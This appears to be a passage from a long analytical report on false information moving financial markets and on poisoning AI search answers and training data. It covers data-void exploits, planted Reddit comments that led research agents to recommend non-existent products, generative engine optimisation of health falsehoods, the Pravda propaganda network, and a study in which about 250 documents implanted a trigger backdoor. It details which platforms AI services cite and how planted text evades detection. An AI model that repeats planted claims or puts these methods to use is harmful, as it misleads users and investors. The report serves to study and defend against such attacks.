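The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million for spreading information that it should have known was false. An appeal court cut the fine to €3 million in 2021, and *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024) reports that France's highest court upheld the reduced fine. Reuters reported that Bloomberg's spokesman had objected that the regulator was punishing a news outlet without having found the hoaxer. As of March 2021, nobody had identified the forgers, according to a letter from the Reporters Committee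 for Freedom of the Press (2021). Human error let the story through, though trading programs may well have acted on the headlines.

### The fake Pentagon explosion

On the morning of May 22, 2023, several Twitter accounts posted an image, probably AI-generated, of smoke beside what they said was the Pentagon. Business Today's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets* (2023) reported that the S&P 500 slipped to 0.29% below its previous close. The dip lasted about ten minutes, according to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023). Kertscher found that the local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30, about 20 minutes after the posts began to spread. If these times are right, prices recovered before the official denial. Nick Waters, an open-source investigator, had already pointed out that nobody else was posting pictures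 or eyewitness accounts.

A social media post preserved in the AI Incident Database (2023) is one source of a much larger figure, a $500 billion swing. The post said that the index fell by 30 points, or about 0.7%. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion, so that fall would be about $250 billion, and the figure reaches $500 billion only if the rebound is added. A fall of 0.29% would be about $100 billion. Snopes (2023) said only that the image may have caused the dip, which is sensible, because a market index often moves that much in a morning for no clear reason.

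### The tariff pause that nobody had announced

At about 8:30 on April 7, 2025, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Donald Trump would consider a 90-day pause on his new tariffs. Hassett said the president was "going to decide what the president's going to decide". More than an hour and a half later, traders began to see a headline in which Hassett said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

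Czopek (2025) traced the next half-hour in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*. The market started to rise at 10:09. At 10:11 Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posted the headline. At 10:13 Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with 850,000 followers and no connection with Bloomberg News, repeated it. CNBC's presenters read it out while trying to explain the rally, and the channel showed it in an on-screen banner. Reuters then published a story that credited CNBC. At 10:33 a CNBC correspondent reported that the White House press secretary had called the story "fake news". The White House denied it on X by 10:38, and Reuters withdrew its story.

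The market began to rise two minutes before Hammer Capital's post appeared, though many accounts say the post started the rally. Hammer Capital said it was repeating a headline that trading desks had been sending out since 10:09. The story grew out of an exaggerated version of Hassett's remark, but nobody has established where the headline came from or shown that there was a deliberate plot.

The market's reaction to the story also helped spread it. The people behind Walter Bloomberg told the Wall Street Journal that they judged the headline credible partly because the market was moving, and CNBC was looking for the cause of the same movement. This is a problem for any AI monitor that uses prices to check the news. Wang and Saxena suggested that a trading agent's own view of the market could help it spot a fabricated report, but at 10:12 that morning, an agent that relied on recent prices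 would have taken the rally as confirmation.

Published estimates of the move range from $2 trillion to $4 trillion. The most precise comes from Dow Jones Market Data, which measured a $2.4 trillion swing in stock values between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*. Most of that gain disappeared after the denial, and the whole episode lasted roughly half an hour. The $4 trillion figure, from a Business Insider headline, probably counts both the rise and the fall. Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, reported that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7%, but that figure is probably measured from the morning's low and so includes gains made before the rumour.

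Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day delay to some tariffs for all countries except China. An AI forecaster that raised its estimate of a pause because of the false headline would have scored well even though its evidence was false.

### Two cases from 2026

On March 10, 2026, the X account of the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. Traders had expected the war with Iran to keep the strait closed for a long time. The price of American crude oil fell by as much as 19%, according to Fortune (2026). Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) reported that the price was still 14% below the previous day's settlement at 1:40 p.m. Oil was already falling before the post appeared, according to Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026), so the post did not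 cause the whole drop.

Someone deleted the post within minutes, and the price recovered part of the loss. The energy department told reporters that its staff had put the wrong caption on a video, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The account belonged to the energy secretary and no one had hacked it or forged the post, so a program that checked only who had published the claim would have accepted it.

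The second case looks more deliberate. On September 1, Chinese investors passed around a message that the White House had asked the American communications regulator for a 12-month exemption from import restrictions on optical modules, which connect computers in data centres. Shares in Chinese manufacturers jumped, then lost some of their gains when investors began to doubt the message, as China Fund News reported in *一篇“假作文”，引发的跳水* (2026). The regulator had not formally announced a general ban on the modules, so there was no such ban to exempt them from. The industry insider whose name was on the message said someone had impersonated him. Some market participants accused a small group of spreading such stories and using fast trading tools to sell to slower investors, but the newspaper gave no evidence identifying anyone.

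### What the episodes have in common

| Episode | Largest reported move | Time until correction | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines, 2008 | −76% in about 3 minutes | 23 minutes | Closed 11.2% down |
| Associated Press, 2013 | About −1% in 2 minutes | 2 minutes | Recovered within minutes |
| Vinci, 2016 | −18% in 8 minutes | 8 minutes | Closed more than 4% down |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | −0.3% | About 20 minutes | Recovered, probably before the denial |
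| Tariff pause, 2025 | $2.4 trillion in 10 minutes | 24 minutes | Lost most of the gain |
| Tanker escort, 2026 | −14% to −19%, partly from other causes | Minutes, by deletion | Recovered part of the loss |

Most of the false stories came through a channel that traders already trusted, or one that looked like a trusted channel. In 2015, Twitter's shares rose by more than 8% after a fake article in Bloomberg's format reported a $31 billion takeover offer for the company, according to *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'* (Jones, 2025). The Pentagon image had the weakest source and the smallest effect of the six cases in the table.

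Price moves seem to be larger when markets are already nervous. Investors were worried about tariffs in 2025 and the oil supply in 2026, and in both cases the story was about that worry. The United story resurfaced during a banking crisis, and the AP hoax came eight days after the Boston Marathon bombing. But these cases made the news because prices moved. Hoaxes that traders ignored leave little trace, so the table cannot show how often a false headline moves prices.

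The claims were also short and easy to check. A trader can act on "Vinci has dismissed its finance director" without reading further, and a journalist can disprove it with one phone call. The corrections therefore came within minutes, though even two minutes is a long time for a program that trades in milliseconds. A false report of secret merger talks could go uncorrected for much longer, because the companies might refuse to comment even if it were untrue.

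## Getting planted pages into AI search answers

A page aimed at an AI search assistant has to turn up in a search, unlike a false headline on a news feed. Methods for achieving this existed before AI search assistants. In search poisoning, attackers build pages that rank high for chosen queries, so that people who type those words find the attacker's version first.

### From a list of links to one answer

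In November 2017 a gunman killed worshippers at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Before officials had released any information, people published false claims that left-wing groups were responsible, and searches for the town's name brought up those claims. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* and point out that the page of search results at least gave readers some clues, because it showed an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums and no reputable outlets.

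An AI assistant's answer usually lacks those clues, because the assistant merges the pages it retrieves into a few paragraphs. A planted page doesn't have to be the top result or attract a click, as long as the model reads it. Its claim may then appear in the same confident prose as the rest of the answer, sometimes without a link. AI search can also make an attacker's job harder, because a model often reads more pages than a hurried person would, so a false claim on a well-covered subject has to compete with more sources.

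A planted page has no competition on a subject that nobody else has written about. BBC reporter Thomas Germain needed 20 minutes to get the false claim that he was a world-champion competitive hot-dog eater into answers from ChatGPT and Google. The BBC also found manipulated answers about health and personal finance.

### What gets a page picked up

A planted page has to match the query. One of the Cornell Tech researchers whose experiments are described below told 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that text resembling the user's question is "particularly convincing when it comes to an LLM". Guerra and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions from a benchmark of difficult web searches and compared 894 relevant pages that it retrieved with 4,153 that it did not. Pages that used technical terms correctly had 2.3 times the odds of retrieval, and pages with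 statistics had 2.1 times the odds. Pages stuffed with keywords, an old search-spam tactic, had odds nearly two-thirds lower. These are only correlations, and when the same researchers planted 46 pages with a set of such features and 10 without, the features made no detectable difference.

The site that hosts a page matters far more. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search services and collected 17,211 citations. Twenty sites supplied 70.8% of the citations on Baidu's Wenxin, but only 20.5% on DeepSeek. Google's AI search and Grok cited Reddit most, while Perplexity cited YouTube most. Wenxin cited sites owned by Baidu 13.7 times as often as the other services did.

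Many of the sites that AI services often cite let anyone publish. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms linked to such sites, and met only low or moderate barriers to both on 15 of them. They then wrote five pairs of matched articles about little-known places. They published one article from each pair on a platform that AI services often cited, and the other on a platform they rarely or never cited. The often-cited platform produced the first result in all five pairs. On the most successful of the other platforms, it took 20 posts before any AI service picked one up, and a self-hosted blog with 40 posts had no citations after a week.

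Search engines favour new pages on new subjects, which helps planted pages get into AI answers, though not immediately. In the services that picked up articles by Liu and colleagues, the first citation came between one day and more than five days after publication. Deleting a false page may not change the answers right away either. The researchers deleted their articles after 11 days, and ByteDance's assistant Doubao was still citing one of their invented topics four days later.

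### Data voids

A data void is a search topic on which little reliable material exists, so poor sources rank high. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, who first described data voids in search engines, identified five ways manipulators use them. Manipulators can publish during breaking news before facts are available, coin a new term, or revive an old one that serious writers have abandoned. They can also give a known idea a different name, so that searches for the new name miss the reliable material, or encourage loaded questions that reputable sources have never addressed.

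Guerra and colleagues tested all five on the live web. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft are always red, which they tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. They published a single page for each claim. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 responses. The planted page's content or link appeared in 156 of them (31%).

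| Where the page was | Responses in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Established site, more than six years old | 101 of 180 (56%) |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 55 of 189 (29%) |
| New site, not submitted | 0 of 135 (0%) |

The zero is probably because search engines had not found those pages, not because the models distrusted them, since the pages in the last two rows were on the same free hosting service. Manual submission and the longer wait may also explain why new sites did better here than the self-hosted blog in the Liu study.

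Breaking news was the most successful strategy and loaded questions were the least successful, perhaps because they make the models more cautious. A page with a claim tied to the Epstein files, a subject with very heavy coverage, appeared in only one of nine responses. That is a single case, but it fits the idea that existing coverage protects a subject from planted pages.

Of the 149 responses that cited or used the planted material, 40 added a warning, for example that the claim was unverified. The other 109, or 22% of all responses, passed it on without one. Asking a sceptical question instead of a neutral one raised the share of warnings from 16% to 41%, but made no statistically significant difference to how often the planted page appeared.

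These results assume that somebody has already persuaded the user to ask about the attacker's subject, since a user is unlikely to search for a newly coined term by chance. That assumption isn't needed for breaking news, which people search for anyway, or for an AI monitor that automatically searches for every new event. State propaganda may also benefit from data voids. Guerra and colleagues cite research that attributes the presence of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to these voids, not to the volume of material those sites publish.

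### The made-up concept

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues planted articles on nine publishing platforms. Each platform got one article on each of three topics: an invented concept, an invented product and a real debate about technology. The articles contained distinctive phrases and figures that the researchers could recognise later. Over the next seven days, they collected 1,004 responses from the ten AI search services. Of these, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

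| Topic | Services that cited it | Responses citing it, after first citation | Responses repeating a planted detail, after first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Four AI services that mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) cited the made-up concept, and so did four Chinese services. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, counts only the first four.

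The percentages in the table start from the day each service first cited an article, so they exclude services that never cited one and the days before the first citation. A citation also does not mean the article shaped the answer. Perplexity cited the invented concept in 37% of its responses after the first citation but never repeated a planted detail.

The planted pages probably had less effect on answers about the existing debate because many other people had written about it. That doesn't explain why they also had less effect on answers about the invented product, which was as new to the web as the concept. More likely, those pages had to compete with pages about real products, which also come up when someone asks which product to buy. Liu and colleagues say their design cannot isolate a single cause.

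Southern also reported that the other topics mostly failed, which is true of the main test but understates an attacker's chances. The researchers repeated the exercise with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and entertainment, and published only three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics reached at least three services, and 680 of 2,100 responses (32%) cited the posts. An attacker who invents a subject can therefore expect some success. The evidence is much less useful for judging whether an attacker could change answers on a subject that already has good coverage, such as a large company's finances.

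Publishing more articles increased citations, but with diminishing returns. An invented topic with one article on the Chinese portal Sohu drew 24 citations across the ten services, while another with 20 articles drew 128.

### Comments on pages that AI systems already read

Instead of trying to get a new page noticed, an attacker can add a comment to an existing one. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They studied research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with sources. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, all built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The searches were real, but the researchers' software added the planted text to the results before they reached the agent, so the text never appeared on the live web.

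The agents' searches kept returning the same pages even though the wording changed each time, which makes the agents easier to target. Sites with content from ordinary users, mostly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved, and one agent found the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that came up most often and added to its search excerpt about 13 words recommending something that does not exist.

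| Agent | Exposure | Reports naming the invented item, all runs | Reports naming it, exposed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

Reports named the invented item only when the agent had retrieved the altered page, so the overall success rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the following rate. The attack succeeded in 22% to 37% of all runs. News coverage of the study has often given its result as 38% to 51%, which is the range in the last column.

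In a short excerpt, 13 words stand out, so the researchers also gave the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end, and altered three pages per topic instead of one. The planted text was then at most 4% of what an agent retrieved, but the agents still named the invented item in 30% to 53% of exposed runs.

The attack failed on some topics because the agents never saw the planted text. No agent retrieved the altered page for questions about weight-loss supplements, where few user-written pages recurred and health authorities' websites probably dominated the results. On cryptocurrency investments, the agents read the planted text but often ignored it. STORM never named the invented coin, and the other two agents named it in 30% or fewer of exposed runs. The researchers suspect that models are more cautious about recommending an unknown cryptocurrency than an unknown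 roadside assistance company. Co-STORM recommended the roadside assistance company in two-thirds of exposed runs, and STORM recommended it in all of them. The attack also worked poorly on product comparisons, perhaps because a question about two named vacuum cleaners leaves little room for a third.

The supplement result proved fragile. After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already planting comments of this kind. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from such communities through Co-STORM. The agent saw the planted text in only 99 of the reports (21.5%), but it named a non-existent compound in 46 of those, or 10% of all reports. The search results had protected the earlier supplement questions, while the model itself was about as easily misled about supplements as about other topics.

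The simulation does not account for the chance that moderators delete the comment or that a search engine leaves it out of the excerpt. For commercial agents, the researchers measured only where citations came from, because an attack would have meant planting falsehoods on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (three of 748) in those by OpenAI's equivalent, so exposure may differ greatly between products.

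### A false claim among good sources

Generative engine optimisation means writing and placing web content so that AI answers mention or favour something. Lasso Security, an AI security company, tested whether this could also promote a dangerous falsehood on a subject with plenty of reliable coverage. Its researcher Eliya Saban described the experiment in CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026). The team built a normal-looking health website with an article falsely claiming that colloidal silver is a scientifically backed treatment. The page contained no hidden instructions. They tried 17 optimisation techniques and five combinations on five models. Each model also received ten legitimate sources, and a separate model judged whether each answer promoted the claim.

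Four of the five models promoted it under at least one technique. The most effective technique succeeded in 92% of runs against one model, and a combination of two techniques reached 98%. These are the highest results, not averages. The team held retrieval constant, so the results measure only how often a model followed the planted content once it was retrieved.

All five models received the same material, but some retrieved and even cited the false page while rejecting its claim. Models were more likely to repeat the claim when a few other pages seemed to confirm it. Some answers repeated it without citing the website, so a user who checked the links would not have found its source. Saban knew of no confirmed case of anyone spreading health disinformation in exactly this way.

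### The trade exposed on Chinese television

Product sellers have been less restrained. On March 15, 2026, China Central Television showed an industry insider inventing a fitness wristband with impossible technical features. He used special software to generate more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026).

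The Beijing newspaper 北京青年报 described the wider business in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). Some providers mass-produced reviews and passed off non-existent experts as doctors at leading hospitals. An obscure liquor brand used small websites to publish articles ranking it above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous spirits, and several AI services then put it in their top ten. A typical provider asks the AI services about a client's product before and after publishing, and treats the job as done when the answers begin to mention it. Demand comes largely from smaller and newer brands that cannot afford big advertising campaigns. They often sell health devices or cosmetics, which have high profit margins.

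Liu and colleagues paid one provider only $14 to promote an invented research method. Within 28 minutes, the provider had published 13 posts on five platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated the planted details. One purchase is not enough to tell how often such services succeed, and an invented method is the easiest kind of subject to promote.

China's internet regulator responded with a campaign against abuses of AI and made "AI data poisoning" a priority target. Laws on advertising and unfair competition already cover much of the conduct. *AI投毒产业链揭秘*, a self-published account by 楼下便利店 (2026), says that Shanghai police solved the country's first case of using AI to spread false claims about a carmaker, and that the Ministry of State Security issued a warning.

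None of this ended the business. 北京青年报 found in June that the television exposure had brought it to more people's attention. Providers had begun to describe their work as "source management" and making AI services describe a brand accurately, rather than as influencing a model's answers. Cases are also hard to prove. Each article may look like routine publicity until an investigator sees the whole set, and the AI answer may have changed by the time anyone tries to reproduce it. The client can blame the provider, the provider can say it only optimised content, and the AI company can say it only collected what was public.

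### Google's spam policy

Google has taken a similar step. Its spam policies now treat attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses" in Search as a violation, and a spam update that began in June 2026 enforces them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Google can demote or remove pages that break these policies, which is a real threat to a site built to mislead.

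A planted comment is a different problem because it sits on somebody else's page. If Google demotes a Reddit thread, it also buries the thread's honest advice, and the person who planted the comment can move to another thread. Planted comments are also hard to detect. The Cornell Tech researchers tried three automated measures of how natural a text looks, and the planted excerpts scored as slightly more fluent than genuine ones. A filter for odd-looking text would therefore remove real users' comments first.

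Victims are poorly placed to report the problem because, as Search Engine Journal notes, no dashboard shows a business whether an AI answer has mentioned it or left it out. A restaurant that loses customers to an invented rival may never learn why. Google's policy also covers only its own search products. Elsewhere, the site that carries the comment has to police it. Reddit says it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns and may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to prove they are human, according to *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026).

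### Promotion and deception

Much generative engine optimisation is ordinary marketing. A manufacturer that publishes accurate specifications, test reports and clear answers to customers' questions improves AI answers, even though its aim is to sell more. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who spoke to 北京青年报, proposed judging the rest by whether the content includes anything untrue. An invented ranking fails that test, and so does false praise, even if it harms no competitor directly.

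His test is useful but too narrow. Suppose a company pays 50 people to post accurate praise of its blood pressure monitor as if they were independent customers. Each statement about the device may be true, but a model that reads them will mistake one advertiser for 50 satisfied buyers. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies undisclosed commercial influence as a risk in its own right. Traditional search engines label the advertisements they sell, but paid posts can enter an AI answer as evidence with no label. A better test would check both whether the content is true and whether it is honest about its source.

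Google has not said how it distinguishes earning a mention from engineering one. Honest businesses need to know, because both can involve finding out which sites the AI services read and getting a product's name onto them.

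## State propaganda networks and AI training data

Governments also want AI systems to repeat their claims. Researchers have looked most closely at the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Researchers agree that chatbots sometimes cite the network, but disagree about whether its operators built it for AI systems and how much it affects the answers people get.

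### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, found the network in late 2023 while investigating a French-language site called pravda-fr. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 related sites. Of these, 147 covered Russian and Ukrainian towns and regions, some since 2013. Another 41 appeared in 2022 and addressed Russian speakers in Ukraine. The other five began publishing in June 2023 and targeted Western countries.

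The sites publish only material that software copies from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates where necessary. One French article mistranslated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months.

*Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), confirmed VIGINUM's finding that the network is connected to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Archived copies of two of the earliest sites carried the company's logo. TigerWeb's owner previously worked for a firm that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government. These links point to a Russian operator, but they don't establish who pays for the network or sets its goals.

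By early 2025 the network had 97 distinct sites at 182 web addresses, according to *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. The nonprofit is also the source of the widely quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year. Its researchers counted the articles that ten of the sites published in 48 hours, an average of 213 per site, and scaled that up to the whole network for a year. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The researchers think their estimate is too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in two days.

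The estimate then changed as others repeated it. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) presented it as a count for 2024 and added that the articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* repeated much the same claim. But the American Sunlight Project had measured only how much the sites published, and most of those articles may never have reached an AI system's answer.

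### Evidence that the sites are written for machines

The argument that the network targets AI systems rests mostly on how hard its sites are for people to use and how few people visit them. The American Sunlight Project found that the sites had no search function, that scrolling often failed, and that pictures overlapped. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. By comparison, the Russian state broadcaster RT has about 14.4 million visitors a month.

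The researchers concluded from this that the text was most likely meant for automated systems. They called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass publication of text so that large language models will absorb it and repeat its point of view. They also suggested that the operators might want to saturate the web or have people see the same claim in several places, and noted that the operators could have all these motives at once.

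Cheap mass publishing would produce the same signs. A contractor paid per article might well build this network without thinking about AI. The researchers point out that the network's Western sites date from the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the sites for Ukrainian towns, which copy text in the same way, began in April 2022, and the oldest regional portals are from 2013. The operators seem to have extended an old method to new countries. They also optimised the sites for search engines, which is as useful for reaching people as for reaching chatbots.

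John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now produces propaganda in Moscow, has given the clearest statement of intent. At a round table there in January 2025, he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." Dougan has his own fake local news sites, and the Pravda network has republished some of his fabricated stories, but NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs the network.

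Dougan also has reasons to exaggerate. He told Australia's ABC that his websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent" of the world's AI, according to an article by Alena Radina for the University of Technology Sydney (2025). That figure is close to the 32% and 33% that NewsGuard had published in its audits, so he may have been repeating a critic's statistic as a boast. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets. Dougan's remarks do show that at least one propagandist in Moscow is trying to influence AI through the web. The claim that the Pravda network's operators share this aim is only a reasonable inference.

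### Retrieval is quick, training is slow

A propaganda article can affect an AI answer through live retrieval or through training. Through retrieval, it can affect answers within days of publication, until the search engine drops the page or the assistant's operator blocks the site. Blocking is difficult because the network keeps adding new addresses and the sites it copies from still carry the same claims.

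A planted article usually takes months to affect a model through training, and it does so only if the developer keeps it after removing duplicates and low-quality pages. Removing duplicates could greatly reduce the Pravda network's influence on models, since much of its output is the same articles repeated across dozens of sites, but developers rarely publish how they clean their data.

Deleting a web page does not remove its claims from a model that has already learned them. Developers can correct specific answers with further training, and an assistant that searches the web can find better sources, so DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) goes too far in arguing that the only remedy is to retrain the whole model at great expense. But developers can correct only the falsehoods they know about, and someone who runs a downloaded model without web access gets whatever the model learned.

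The network's claims could reach AI systems through Wikipedia, since assistants retrieve its pages and developers train models on them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four-fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in English. A Wikipedia sentence that cites one of the network's articles may repeat the article's claim. The researchers saw signs of coordination in the pattern of links, but they did not identify who added them, and most of the links led to the older regional sites, which an ordinary editor might cite for local news from Crimea.

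### The Common Crawl audit

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. Each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion items. In an April 2026 audit, DFRLab searched the archive for material from known Russian and Chinese operations, then tested whether a model had learned any of it.

In November 2024 the archive held only 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000. Even compared with a single monthly release, that is only one item in 50,000. The researchers attribute the growth partly to the site's directory of its pages, which guides crawlers. Ordinary news sites use such directories too, so the directory is weak evidence of a plan to reach AI.

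The researchers looked for signs of learning in the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. A base model has not yet been trained to act as a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. They gave the model the opening sentence of a known article. If it continued with the rest word for word, it had almost certainly seen that text in training.

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 |
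|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025 | Could not be tested properly, because most was newer than the model's data |
| One RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Not reproduced |
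| Glassbridge news pages | Pages present, but no article text in those checked | Not reproduced |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, linked to Glassbridge | Readable text | Reproduced almost word for word |

In 2024, Google's threat analysts gave the name Glassbridge to a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites distribute Chinese state media under other names. A technical accident reduced the group's effect on training data. Its news pages load their text with a script after the page opens. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it saved the pages without their text. The press releases on the same sites were ordinary text, so the crawler could save them. One of them, from the state broadcaster CGTN, promoted a documentary about the Iraq war. It also appeared on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Meta may have collected it from somewhere other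 than a Glassbridge site.

The audit shows that state propaganda can get through a large developer's filters. For the Pravda network, it shows only that the network's articles are in an archive that developers may use. No one has yet shown that any model learned from them. The researchers predict that the articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", but the articles make up a small share of the archive, which is a reason to doubt the prediction outside narrow subjects.

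A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily present its claims as true. A base model that receives the first sentence of an RT story will continue in RT's style, just as it might continue a novel. If someone asks the chatbot version whether the laboratories exist, its answer also depends on the many articles that reject the claim and on its later training. The negative results are just as hard to interpret, because models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data, so Llama could have trained on the Doppelgänger pages without being able to recite them.

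### How much text it takes

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a chosen trigger phrase appeared. This much-quoted figure suggests that poisoning training data is easy. It comes from a laboratory study of models with up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The number of documents needed stayed about the same as the models and their training data grew, so an attacker may not have to fill any fixed share of the data.

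DFRLab cites the study as a reason for alarm and calls the study's models very large, although the Llama model in DFRLab's own audit is about 31 times the size of the largest of them. The laboratory attack was much easier than changing what a model says about a war, so it means little that the 40,000 archived Pravda articles would be 160 times the number the attack needed.

A trigger can be a phrase that appears only in the planted documents, so no other training data teaches the model to respond to it differently. Researchers can also measure the effect easily by giving the model the same prompt with and without the phrase and using a program to check whether the output turns into nonsense.

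Articles that deny a political claim can offset those planted to support it. People ask about the claim in many ways, and the planted text may make an answer only slightly more sympathetic, which takes human judgement to detect. The developer's later training may also weaken the effect. To prove that planted articles caused a change, researchers would need a second model trained on the same data without those articles, and training two models of commercial size would be extremely expensive.

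Planting a fact on an obscure subject may be more like planting a trigger. When researchers at DFRLab gave Llama the name of a company from a press release connected with Glassbridge firms, the model reliably reproduced the company's phone number and web address. Few other pages would have contradicted those details. If the same holds for falsehoods, data voids exist in training too, and a state would have more success inventing an incident in a small village than rewriting the history of a well-covered war. Nobody has yet tested this with a real propaganda campaign.

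### A third of answers or one in twenty

The best-known audits of the Pravda network put questions to chatbots that could search the web, so they mostly measure retrieval. When NewsGuard tested the claim that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, a chatbot cited a Pravda article from February 20, 2025, about two weeks before the audit came out. No developer could have trained and released a new model in that time.

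NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Seven months later, Alyukov and colleagues reported a rate of 5% in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, all of them also in NewsGuard's audit |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in 3 styles | 13 questions, 5 of them adapted from NewsGuard |
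| Repetition | Each prompt once per chatbot | Each question 8 times per chatbot, from 2 countries |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

Chatbots linked to the network at similar rates in the two audits, 12% and 8%, but repeated its claims at very different rates. The audits therefore found similar exposure but different rates of following, though a link is only a rough sign of what a chatbot read.

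Much of the gap probably comes from the prompts. NewsGuard used neutral questions, prompts that assumed the claim was true, and prompts that tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The 33% combines all three, so it is not the failure rate for neutral questions alone. Still, when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether the soldiers had burned the effigy, four of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact.

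Differences in scoring explain some of the remaining gap. In the later audit, 34 answers linked to the network. Four used the link to support a false claim, and another 20 did not endorse the claim but called it unverified or described "conflicting reports". If those 20 counted as failures, as they might under NewsGuard's rule, the overall rate would rise from 5% to about 10%. That is still far below 33%, although also counting cautious answers without a Pravda link could raise it further.

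Both samples are smaller than they look. NewsGuard covered only 15 claims, chosen because the network had spread them. Alyukov and colleagues used 13 questions, and three of their four chatbots reached the same verdict almost every time they were asked, so repeating the questions added little information. Copilot alone produced 28 of the 34 Pravda links, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none, so a different choice of chatbots could have changed the result considerably.

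### Grooming and data voids

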